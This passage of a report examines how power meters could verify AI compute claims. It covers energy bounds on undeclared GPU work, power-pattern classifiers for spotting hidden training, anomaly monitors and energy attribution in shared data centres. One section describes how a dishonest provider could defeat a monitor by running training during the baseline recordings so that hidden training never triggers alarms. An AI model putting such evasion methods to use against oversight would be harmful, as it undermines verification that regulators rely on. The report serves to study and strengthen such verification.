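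The upper figure falls to 0.91 when calculated with the speeds reached in the tests instead of the published speeds, and to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that any undeclared work was also 16-bit. That assumption might be reasonable if the main worry is a secret training run, since Kimpson and colleagues think a developer would be unlikely to train a leading model in 8-bit integers.

### What would make the bound smaller?

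The verifier could learn more by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy. It would then know roughly how much energy each operation should have used, instead of having to accept any value from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this would lower the bound to 0.34 if the two sets of hardware differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation.

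They based that allowance on A100s, whose results agreed to within 2% to 3% across cards. A difference of 0.2 picojoules might be more realistic for another manufacturer's hardware, and would make the bound about 0.54.

To get the bound down to 0.34, the verifier must also know the clock speed at which the provider's chips ran, because clock speed determines voltage. Without it, rerunning the work barely improves the bound, which stays at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the facility could lock the clock speed, or an external sensor could detect it from electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is deployable today.

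The remaining steps rely on assumptions about the undeclared work. The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. When Kimpson and colleagues ran layers from a real language model, each additional operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. If undeclared work always took that much energy, the same spare energy would allow only a fifth as many operations, and the bound would fall to 0.071. However, they tested only two configurations of one model's layers and don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

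Finally, the verifier could assume that the card was never in the cold state that drew 62.9 watts, since it was working during the period. This narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining bound comes from the overhead, and a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would cut the bound to 0.030.

| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row includes those above) | Upper bound on undeclared work | Possible today? |
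|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | Only with a separate check on what ran |
| Energy of the declared work when run again at a known clock speed | 0.34 | No, because no trusted way to learn the clock speed is ready |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the tested model layers | 0.071 | The verifier would have to assume it |
| The card was never cold during the period | 0.059 | The verifier would have to assume it, but it is plausible |

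All four figures also assume that the declared work really took place.

### One type of GPU, and no data centre

These bounds apply to a single GPU. The tests used several cards, but all were A100s from one cluster. The readings came from the chips' own energy counters, which is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody has a motive to falsify the results. A verifier's external meter would also measure the energy lost in power conversion and used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

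Kimpson and colleagues also couldn't test different clock speeds. Including more speeds would probably widen the range of energy that honest computation uses, and might reduce the energy needed for an extra operation. Both effects would increase the 1.16 figure.

Nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues leave it as an open question. Multiplying the single-card results by 20,000 would give about 6.6 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations a month for the 0.41 that the tests achieved, and about 10²⁴ for the 0.059. Even the lower figure is a tenth of the EU's training threshold. Both figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because a real site has many chips with different workloads and shared cooling, and the provider decides how to divide the work among them.

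The bounds may also be too low for inference. They assume that honest 16-bit work uses at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, but decoding in small batches easily exceeds that. If the honest range ran from 1.10 to 10 picojoules, the same formula would give a worst case of about 1.8. The worst case can never exceed 2, because the time limit still applies. Slow decoding would also leave the chip with less free time than the formula assumes, so 1.8 is probably too pessimistic.

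### What does this mean for an honest provider?

A bound of 1.16 describes how far off a dishonest provider's figures might be without being detected. It doesn't mean that an honest provider's figures are likely to be wrong by 116%. If the provider's records are accurate, computation and energy can match quite closely.

Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of large matrix workloads that pushed NVIDIA's B200 chip to its power limit. When they assumed a fixed amount of energy per operation, their predictions were off by 5.9% on average and by 25% at most. Their full model, which also accounts for voltage and for how data moves around the chip, reduced the average error to 0.7%. Moving data accounted for 17.9% of the energy in one standard matrix multiplication, even though arithmetic dominates that kind of work.

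Karfakis and colleagues got similar accuracy for whole language models. They predicted the energy of inference on A100s with an average error of 3.4% for single GPUs and 6.8% for groups of them, without fitting their energy model to any of those runs. But they knew the language model, the batch size and the length of each sequence. Running time alone would have predicted energy poorly, because A100 runs that took nearly the same time differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU.

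A provider that declares only its total number of operations could be wrongly suspected of hiding work. The busy chat service, for example, did 2 × 10²⁴ operations with 10 gigawatt-hours. At the top 16-bit rate of 2.19 picojoules per operation, its declared work would account for about 4.4 × 10¹² joules, and the highest overhead for 20,000 GPUs would account for another 5.2 × 10¹² joules. The GPUs used about 2 × 10¹³ joules, so about half their energy would appear to have gone to undeclared work.

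The provider could avoid this by declaring prefill and decode separately, along with the number format, batch sizes and length of the cached histories. The verifier could then compare the energy with a rate for that kind of work. The provider might reasonably object to disclosing such detailed commercial information to show that its chips spend a lot of time fetching data.

Even then, passing the check wouldn't prove that the declaration was complete. If the provider's chips use 42% of their capacity for 16-bit matrix work, the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to another 1.16 times their full 16-bit capacity, even if the provider is honest. At 90% use, the time limit leaves room for only 0.2 times that capacity. Large matrix multiplications can keep a GPU's tensor cores busy about 95% of the time, according to Liu and colleagues, so a provider doing mostly prefill might get fairly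 close to 90%. A provider doing mostly decode can't, because its chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

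## Can the pattern of power draw show what kind of work ran?

Training, inference and other kinds of computing make a chip's power draw rise and fall in different ways. In tests on single machines, classifiers (programs that sort recordings into categories) have distinguished training from other work with about 97% or 98% accuracy. A provider could use such a classifier to support a claim that its chips ran only inference, but it wouldn't measure how much inference they ran.

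### The beat of a training run

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight should change to improve the output, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, the chip changes the weights. This mostly involves moving data to and from memory, so power usually dips before the next step begins.

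A large training run has a more pronounced power cycle, because its chips must combine their results before any can continue. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, describes how the chips compute in near lockstep, pause to exchange data, then resume computing. An H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds at each pause. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging data, and the cycle typically repeats about once a second.

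Power draw during inference usually has no such regular rhythm. Each decode pass produces a token for each request in the batch, but requests start and finish at different times, so the batch keeps changing. Prefill adds short bursts of higher power whenever new requests arrive.

The level of activity is a much poorer guide to what kind of work ran than its timing is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. Prefill was among the closest matches.

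### Learning what training looks like

The obvious way to build a classifier is to collect labelled examples of training, inference and other work, and train software to tell them apart. Two of the 2026 studies used a random forest, a set of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree classifies a recording by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether most of the variation is slow, and the forest uses the most common classification.

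In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other computing. The AI recordings came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Software reduced each recording to 30 numbers, including how much of the variation fell in each frequency band, how regularly the current repeated, and how much of the time it was quiet.

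The classifier sorted 97% of recordings correctly into the three groups when Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models it had not learned from. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%. For each model, the inference and training recordings used the same batch size, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by batch size. Accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to 38,000, so the method didn't need an especially fast probe.

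However, none of the inference recordings included decode. They contained only forward passes over existing text, as in prefill, so the 97% doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises a model writing an answer. Decode should be easier to distinguish from training, since it does much less arithmetic, but that needed a separate test.

Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips themselves instead of an external probe, recording nine signals once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When it learned from eight types of GPU, it was right more than 99% of the time on the ninth.

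This is limited evidence that a power meter alone could show what kind of work ran, because power was only one of the nine signals. All nine also come from the chips themselves, so the operator could tamper with them. None of Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs served many users at once, whereas commercial providers do.

The classifier also labelled about 3% of non-training windows as training. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a chip that ran only inference would produce about 88 false flags a day. A verifier could wait for several flags in a row before acting, but this would help only if the errors didn't cluster, and they might well cluster, since a workload that looks like training for 30 seconds may look like it for hours.

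A classifier can also fail on work unlike the examples it learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings. Neither version misclassified any decode as training, but one misclassified 2% of prefill as training, and the other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, misclassified all the prefill that way.

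A provider with many coding agents might do a lot of prefill, so the second version could flag it constantly. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies measured current differently and the rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate on the original recordings. But the verifier wouldn't have known in advance which version would fail.

### One meter for a whole site

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating power cycle of training in the power draw of an entire site. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated the power draw. They based the training part on a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which power is high for 55% to 80% of each cycle. In each simulated site, one large job used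 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to determine whether the large job was training or inference.

The beat of a real training run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar for following a tone that changes pitch. They cut each five-minute trace into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power varied at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The software then chose one frequency in each piece to get the highest possible score:

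V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / N

L is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its piece, on a logarithmic scale. J is how far the chosen frequency moves from one piece to the next, in steps of 1/16 Hz, and N is the number of pieces. A drifting beat scores well because it stands out in every piece and moves little between them. The strongest frequencies in inference are mostly random, so following them requires large jumps, which lower the score.

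The threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of five-minute traces without a large training run. At that threshold, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs, even when the beat drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because each reading combined the high and low parts of a typical cycle and the beat almost disappeared. Meta's monitoring system logs rack readings only every few seconds, which would be too slow, and a utility's billing meter would be far too slow.

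A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute traces means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by combining the evidence from each whole day.

Whether detection would work as well at a real site depends largely on how inference behaves there. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't checked it against measured power. They also simulated five non-training loads with a regular cycle, and three detection methods each misclassified at least 97% of those traces as training. One of the five was inference with demand that rose and fell about once a second. Ordinary chat traffic probably doesn't do that, but they expect that servers reserved for prefill, or a large batch of offline jobs, might have a similar cycle. An honest provider that evaluated a model in bulk overnight could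 therefore appear to be training one.

The site's electrical equipment can also hide the pattern. Racks with the *EasyRider* power supply would turn the sudden power swings of training into gradual changes over tens of seconds, to protect the grid. A meter on the grid's side would then not detect the swings, so the verifier would need one between the power supply and the chips.

All four studies also tested training that an operator had tried to disguise. Detection stayed high against most attempts, but in three studies it fell sharply against the hardest ones.

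### Recording what permitted work looks like

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a classifier built from general examples would work against a government determined to fool it. They suggest instead that an inspector get temporary access to the provider's code, confirm that the chips are running permitted work, such as inference for the provider's most popular models, and record the power draw. The inspector would then only have to check that new readings resemble the recordings, and would ask to see the code again if they didn't.

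With this design, the verifier doesn't have to predict what forbidden work might look like. Hidden training is also harder to disguise, because it has to closely resemble the provider's own inference rather than just differ from ordinary training.

Kimpson tested the idea on one H200, using 23.4 hours of current recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of these three. This method splits the data at random until each five-second window is on its own, and it gives unusual windows higher scores because they take fewer splits to separate. Kimpson then set the threshold so that only 5% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings scored above it.

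The monitoring software scored a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold. On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside permitted inference in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, though in 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the rest, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

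The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Those 28 minutes of decode produced no false alarms, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour, or 150 a day for each GPU. The test day included no permitted prefill.

### When the recordings are wrong

The method depends on the recordings of permitted work being complete and honest. Kimpson changed what they contained and ran the same test day again:

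| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idle | No episodes detected | No alarms |

In the second row, the monitor flagged idling as suspicious because nobody had recorded an idle chip. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem and could add the missing recordings.

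The third row is more worrying. The model had still learned only from decode, so it gave idle windows high scores. Because those windows were now in the set that determined the threshold, the threshold rose above their scores and above the scores for hidden training. The monitor would never have raised an alarm, and the verifier would probably have taken this as a sign that no training was hidden.

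A dishonest provider could cause the same failure by running some training while the inspector was recording. Training in the recordings used to fit the model would make the model treat it as normal, and training in the recordings used to set the threshold would raise the threshold. Kimpson found that a small amount of training could be enough, and that it caused no extra alarms during permitted work.

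The verifier can test for this by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor reacts. In this test, the working monitor flagged all the windows of ordinary training, and the monitor in the third row flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is fairly easy to detect. With slightly contaminated recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it but missed the hardest-to-detect hidden training. So the test has to include training that looks as much like the permitted work as possible.

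Even honest recordings can go out of date. When Kimpson used about four minutes of decode from one day as the reference, the test flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Using recordings from several days helped, but the experiment covered only one small model. A commercial provider may run dozens of models under constantly changing demand, and the inspector would need to record all of them and return after major changes. Kimpson didn't test how much work this would take.

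Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier record permitted work on its own chips. This would make it harder for the provider to contaminate the recordings, but the patterns would have to be the same on the provider's chips. The variation between days on a single H200 suggests matching patterns across chips could be difficult.

### What would this add to an inference claim?

If the recordings are sound, the absence of alarms is decent evidence that a chip ran only the inference its operator declared. An alarm is harder to interpret because, in Kimpson's design, it means that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training, a scientific simulation or a new, unrecorded model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip ran non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

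None of these methods counts operations. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson designed their classifiers to use only the shape of the signal, so that a chip's overall power level wouldn't affect the result. Their probe detects only changes in current, so it can't measure a steady one. A verifier would need a separate energy meter to estimate the amount of computation, and the bounds that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for the A100 show how imprecise that estimate can be.

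The pattern might still help tighten the estimate. Decode generally takes much more energy per operation than prefill, so a verifier who knew how long the chips spent on each could choose a better conversion rate. Kimpson's results suggest that the two are easy to distinguish, since a monitor that had no recordings of prefill flagged all of it. But nobody has tried to measure the mix of the two on a busy server, where both can run at the same time.

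Chips running inference can also be helping to train a model, by generating its responses for reinforcement learning. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tested set-ups that use separate groups of GPUs, such as 16 for generating responses and 64 for training. A classifier that monitored only the 16 could correctly label their work as inference, even though it was part of training a model.

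Generation can take up much of a reinforcement learning run. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026), it took 49% to 58% of the average step time for a model with 32 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its training threshold, so a verifier would need to know what the provider did with the responses, which power draw can't show. If the two groups of chips take turns, regular pauses in the generating chips' work might be a clue, but in some of Sharma's set-ups both groups work at once.

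Agents are a more ordinary source of doubt. The coding agent that Luo and colleagues tested kept switching between decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson's permitted work included steady decode, steady prefill and an idle chip, but nothing that kept switching between them.

No study has tested whether this would raise false alarms, but Kimpson's results suggest that it might. The monitor flagged 5 of 850 windows of permitted decode, and each was the first window of its run, so the start of decode may look unusual even when the rest doesn't. Kimpson's windows last five seconds and begin one second apart, so a single switch appears in about five consecutive windows. Three flagged windows are enough to raise an alarm. An agent with a server to itself might switch hundreds of times in one job. A busy provider would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because other customers' requests would fill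 most of the gaps.

The inspector could add recordings of agents to those of permitted work, but this might make hidden training harder to detect. The threshold in Kimpson's test was 0.629, and the hidden training that most resembled permitted work scored as low as 0.658. If windows from an agent scored only slightly higher than the permitted work already recorded, a threshold set above them could miss that training.

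## Whose compute does the meter record when a data centre is shared?

A power meter adds up the electricity used by everyone whose work runs on the equipment behind it. A verifier has to split that total to find out how much compute one company or model used.

Metered power is harder to attribute under some kinds of sharing than others. Customers in the same building share its cooling but may have their own racks, which the verifier can meter separately. A provider may run training and inference on separate servers or switch the same servers between them. It also keeps spare machines running in case demand rises or something breaks, and several models may rely on the same spares. Two programs may share one GPU. In inference, a chip may process dozens of people's requests in the same batch, and no meter can separate them.

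### Two requests in one batch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU serves two requests together. One is for a long email, with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The other is from a coding agent, with 3,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Each pass through the model uses 3 joules, mostly to fetch the weights, whether it produces a token for one request or for both. Processing the agent's input takes another 100 joules.

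Run separately, the email would take 300 passes and 900 joules, and the agent's call would take 100 passes and 400 joules. Run together, they take 300 passes and 1,000 joules, because the agent's tokens come from passes that the email needs anyway. The 1,000 joules on the meter can reasonably be divided between the two in several ways.

The simplest way to divide the energy is to assign each request 500 joules. Dividing it by tokens instead gives the agent's call 90%, because it has 3,600 of the 4,000 tokens. If an output token counts five times as much as an input token, roughly the ratio in providers' prices, the agent's share falls to 71%.

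A third method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It assigns each request the energy that request adds, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. If the email joins first, it adds 900 joules and the agent's call adds 100. If the agent's call joins first, it adds 400 joules and the email adds 600. The averages are 750 joules for the email and 250 for the agent's call.

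| Rule | Email | Agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 J | 500 J |
| By tokens | 100 J | 900 J |
| By tokens, with output counted five times | 286 J | 714 J |
| Shapley value | 750 J | 250 J |

The Shapley value has the best claim to be a fair way of dividing a chip's energy use among requests. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable requests get equal shares, a request that adds no energy gets a share of zero, and dividing two energy totals separately and adding each request's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined total. But these are conditions about fairness, so no measurement of the chip could show that a regulator who preferred an equal split was wrong.

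A request's fair share of the energy can also differ greatly from its share of the computation. Leaving attention aside, each token takes roughly the same number of operations, so the agent's call accounted for about 90% of the arithmetic in this example. A verifier who converted the call's Shapley share of the energy into operations at the batch's average rate would attribute only 25% of the arithmetic to it. The number of useful operations in a request hardly depends on what else is in the batch, so counting a customer's tokens would be a better way to estimate that customer's compute than dividing the energy.

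### Measuring the shares

Providers have other reasons to divide energy among requests, such as billing and carbon reports. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured how far the usual rules are from the Shapley value. Their system, JouleShare, runs all 255 non-empty subsets of a group of eight requests on a GPU. It measures each run's energy with the chip's power sensor, subtracts the idle power and calculates each request's Shapley value.

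The experiment used 80 groups of requests and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, running on an NVIDIA A800. Each group ran once as a fixed batch and once with the requests arriving half a second apart, which is closer to how a live service works. On average, a fixed batch of eight used 1,989 joules, while the same requests run one at a time used 8,532.

Splitting the energy by tokens assigned nearly a quarter of it to the wrong requests. The published error for fixed batches, 0.440, is about twice that because it counts each misassigned joule twice, once for the request that got too much and once for the request that got too little. The rule misassigned only 5% to 8% of a fixed batch's energy when the batch held chat requests of similar length, but up to 46% for some groups that deliberately mixed short and long requests. It assigned 2,528 joules to one request with 8,254 input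 tokens, although that request's Shapley value was 975 joules.

A live service can't run each batch 255 times, let alone the 4.3 billion times a batch of 32 would need, so the researchers also trained JCalib, a simple statistical model that predicts the Shapley shares from token counts. It misallocated about 6% of the energy in fixed batches and 9% when requests arrived at different times. This is a large improvement, but the tests covered only the GPU's energy, fairly small models and groups chosen in advance.

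Much of the same team worked around this in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They showed that a pass uses a fixed amount of energy, mostly to fetch the weights, plus an amount for each request. With a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, a decode pass used 2.66 joules for one request and 9.15 joules for 256 requests.

The Shapley value then reduces to a short calculation, which assigns each request its own energy plus an equal share of the fixed energy of every pass it joined. In the invented example, the two requests split the fixed energy of the first 100 passes, and the email is assigned all of it for the other 200. In tests with up to 256 requests, the researchers' method, StepSplit, misassigned at most about 3% of the energy. Splitting by tokens misassigned between 7% and 36%.

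StepSplit needs the provider's log of which requests ran in each pass. When requests arrive at different times, it also has to simulate the provider's scheduling software, because removing one request changes when the others run. With the log alone, it misattributed up to 9% of the energy. A verifier couldn't repeat the calculation without access to the log or the software, and could already use the log to count each customer's tokens.

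A customer's share also depends on other customers' requests. When the researchers put the same 32 requests in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, the requests' fair shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been.

Even these two closely related studies treat idle power differently. JouleShare subtracts it because the chip would draw it anyway. StepSplit includes it while the chip is serving requests, and idle power makes up 24% to 46% of the energy that StepSplit divides. Both choices are reasonable, but they could give a customer very different energy bills.

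### Several programs on one GPU

An operator can also run separate programs on one GPU, either by having them take turns or by giving each a part of the chip. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can run as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing cores. The power sensor measures the whole card's power draw, so it can't show how much one partition uses. If programs take turns lasting a few milliseconds, a sensor that updates every 100 milliseconds combines their power draw in each reading.

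The operator therefore has to estimate each program's share, for instance from how long it ran or how busy it kept the chip. Estimates based on time can attribute energy to the wrong user. In one of the StepSplit tests, two requests were generating tokens when a third arrived with 7,142 tokens of input. The pass that read this input took 158 milliseconds instead of the usual 6.7. The third request caused the delay, but dividing the fixed energy by time assigned each of the first two about 24 times as much for that pass as dividing it equally among passes would have.

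Over whole groups of requests, the time rule misplaced about 1% to 6% of the energy, which was still much better than splitting by tokens. But those requests all used the same model in the same program. Separate programs may compete for memory and slow each other down, so the errors could be larger. Idle power is also a problem, because if two programs split it equally and one finishes, the other's share doubles even though its work hasn't changed.

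### Several customers in one building

Sharing a building causes far fewer problems if each customer rents whole servers. The verifier then doesn't need a rule for dividing a server's energy between customers, and can meter the panels that feed one customer's racks, as long as those panels don't also feed another customer's equipment.

Heim and colleagues point out that cloud operators also have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer's work used. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise expect that cloud operators could verify training compute without seeing proprietary information.

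The number of chips and the hours on the bill set an upper limit on the customer's compute. A power meter on the racks would help show how close the chips came to that limit.

Billing records are especially valuable when the cloud operator and the AI developer are separate companies, because the developer can't easily alter them and the operator has a commercial reason to record every hour it can charge for. This advantage disappears when a developer runs its own data centres, and it weakens when the two companies have a close partnership. Heim and colleagues list several leading AI firms in one of these two positions, and they want any rules to also cover a company's internal use of its own hardware.

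According to Heim and colleagues, an operator can't check details such as what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data. If the customer sells a chatbot, the cloud bill shows how many servers it rented, but not which of the chatbot's users' requests they processed.

The bill may not separate training from inference either. A customer could serve a chatbot by day and train a new model on the same servers at night, and pay for the same number of hours as if it had served the chatbot around the clock. Separate meters could measure the two uses if each had its own racks. When they share racks, the verifier also needs a log of which jobs ran when, which the customer's own software produces.

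### Spare machines and cooling

The operator also needs a rule for dividing the energy used by shared equipment. Suppose that in one month model A's servers use 300 megawatt-hours, model B's use 100, and a shared reserve of spare servers uses 40. If the operator divides the reserve's energy in proportion to use, A is assigned 30 megawatt-hours and B 10. If it divides the energy equally, each is assigned 20. If it keeps the reserve only because it has promised B's customers very fast replies, it could reasonably assign all 40 to B, whose total would then be 140 megawatt-hours instead of the 110 it would have under the proportional rule.

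Operators usually account for cooling by multiplying each user's IT energy by the building's power usage effectiveness. This is convenient, but a densely packed rack may need more cooling per kilowatt than an ordinary one.

To convert an energy figure for one customer or model into operations, the verifier has to subtract the energy used by spare machines and cooling, so it needs to know exactly how much the operator added for each.

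### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Google had to choose rules for counting most of these energy uses when it estimated how much energy prompts to its Gemini assistant consumed. Elsworth and colleagues estimated 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025. For comparison, they also calculated a narrower figure that included only active chips in well-used machines, as many benchmarks do.

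| Part of the energy | Full figure | Narrow figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | Not counted |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | Not counted |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | Not counted |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, but some comes from which data centres they included. The narrow figure uses only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, which lowers chip energy from 0.14 to 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes training, data storage, the user's own device or the networks outside Google's data centres.

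The method is a good way to divide a fleet's energy among AI models, because Google's records link each machine to the jobs it ran. The researchers then divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it served, which gives every prompt to the same model an equal share. If the email and the agent's call in the invented example had been Gemini prompts, Google's method would have assigned 500 joules to each.

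To get the median of 0.24 watt-hours, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and published that model's average. The figure is therefore not the median of individually measured prompts. They chose it to represent a typical user, because a small number of prompts that have many tokens or are served by little-used models take a disproportionate amount of energy. That is reasonable for telling people about their own prompts, but it makes the figure unsuitable for calculating a total.

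Suppose 60 of every 100 prompts go to a small model that averages 0.2 watt-hours per prompt, and 40 go to a large one that averages 5. Google's method would give a median of 0.2 watt-hours. Multiplying that by 100 prompts gives 20 watt-hours, but the true total is 212.

A verifier would need the mean energy per prompt and the number of prompts, and Google published neither. The company reports its overall electricity use, which rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, as Joshi (2026) notes in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, 43 terawatt-hours would cover about 60 prompts a day for every person on Earth. Most of that electricity clearly went to other things, but the published figures don't show how much went to Gemini.

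### What other providers have disclosed

Other companies have published less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but Elsworth and colleagues note that he didn't explain what the figure included or how the company had measured it. A year later, OpenAI was still citing independent analysis for ChatGPT's energy use on its page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025).

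The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment in July 2025 that gives the carbon emissions and water use of a typical reply. In a February 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison thought it was still the best data from any major lab, but complained that it didn't separate training energy from inference energy. According to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the earlier finding that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

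No major provider seems to have published measured energy use for its agents. The GitHub Copilot data come closest, but they cover tokens and model calls, not energy. Customers who want an energy figure therefore have to estimate it without the provider's measurements.

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, used eight weeks of his Claude Code logs to estimate the energy used per prompt. His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure for a chat prompt.

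Hausfather took the token counts from the logs, but Anthropic has not published its energy use per token, so he borrowed conversion rates from other people's estimates. Cached tokens made up 96% of the total, and nobody outside the company knows how much energy they take. His estimates ranged from 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt, depending on the method and the energy assumed for cached tokens. Anthropic could presumably narrow the range a lot using its own meters, but it would still have to choose a rule for dividing each batch's energy among the requests in it.

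Measuring energy per session doesn't solve the problem, because sessions differ in how many model calls they contain. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated a median of about 41 watt-hours for a whole Claude Code session, which Hausfather compares with his own median of around 600. Couch's median session had 24 model calls, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred.

The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, estimates the energy of chat and agent sessions for many closed models. The group measures open models on known hardware and matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. These estimates could help a verifier notice an implausible claim, but they can't show how a particular provider batches its requests or how many spare machines it runs.

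Some estimates also give each request a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI, a research group, puts a short message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours on that basis. The share depends on how many requests the model will serve before the company retires it, which nobody knows in advance. It does not belong in an inference report, because that energy was used before the request arrived.

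### Which claims a meter can still check

Sharing a data centre doesn't affect a claim about the whole site's compute, because the total is the same however the operator divides it. Sharing barely affects a claim about a dedicated cluster. Narrower claims, such as those about one model or one customer, depend more on the operator's records.

| Claim about energy use | What the verifier can meter | What else the verifier needs |
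|---|---|---|
| A whole site | The building's supply | Nothing about who used it |
| One customer's dedicated cluster | The panels that feed its racks | Evidence that nobody else used those racks |
| One model on its own servers | The panels that feed those servers | The operator's record of which servers ran the model |
| One model on shared servers | Only the combined total | Records of every job, and a rule for idle time |
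| One customer in shared batches | Only the combined total | A log of every request, and a rule for dividing each batch |

A verifier might be able to test the record in the third row by asking the operator to pause the model briefly, then checking that power draw drops at the right racks and nowhere else. This wouldn't work in the last row, because removing one customer's requests from a half-empty batch may hardly change the power draw.

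Where a rule for dividing the energy is unavoidable, the regulator should probably choose it before anyone reports. In the invented batch, the email's share ranged from 10% to 75% of the energy depending on the rule, even though every reading was correct. An operator who chose the rule afterwards could pick one that kept a favoured customer or model below a limit.

The verifier can also require the operator to account for the whole site, with the shares of all customers and models adding up to the metered total. An operator that understated one share would then have to overstate another. It could attribute the difference to spare machines, which belong to no particular customer, so the verifier would want to meter those separately.

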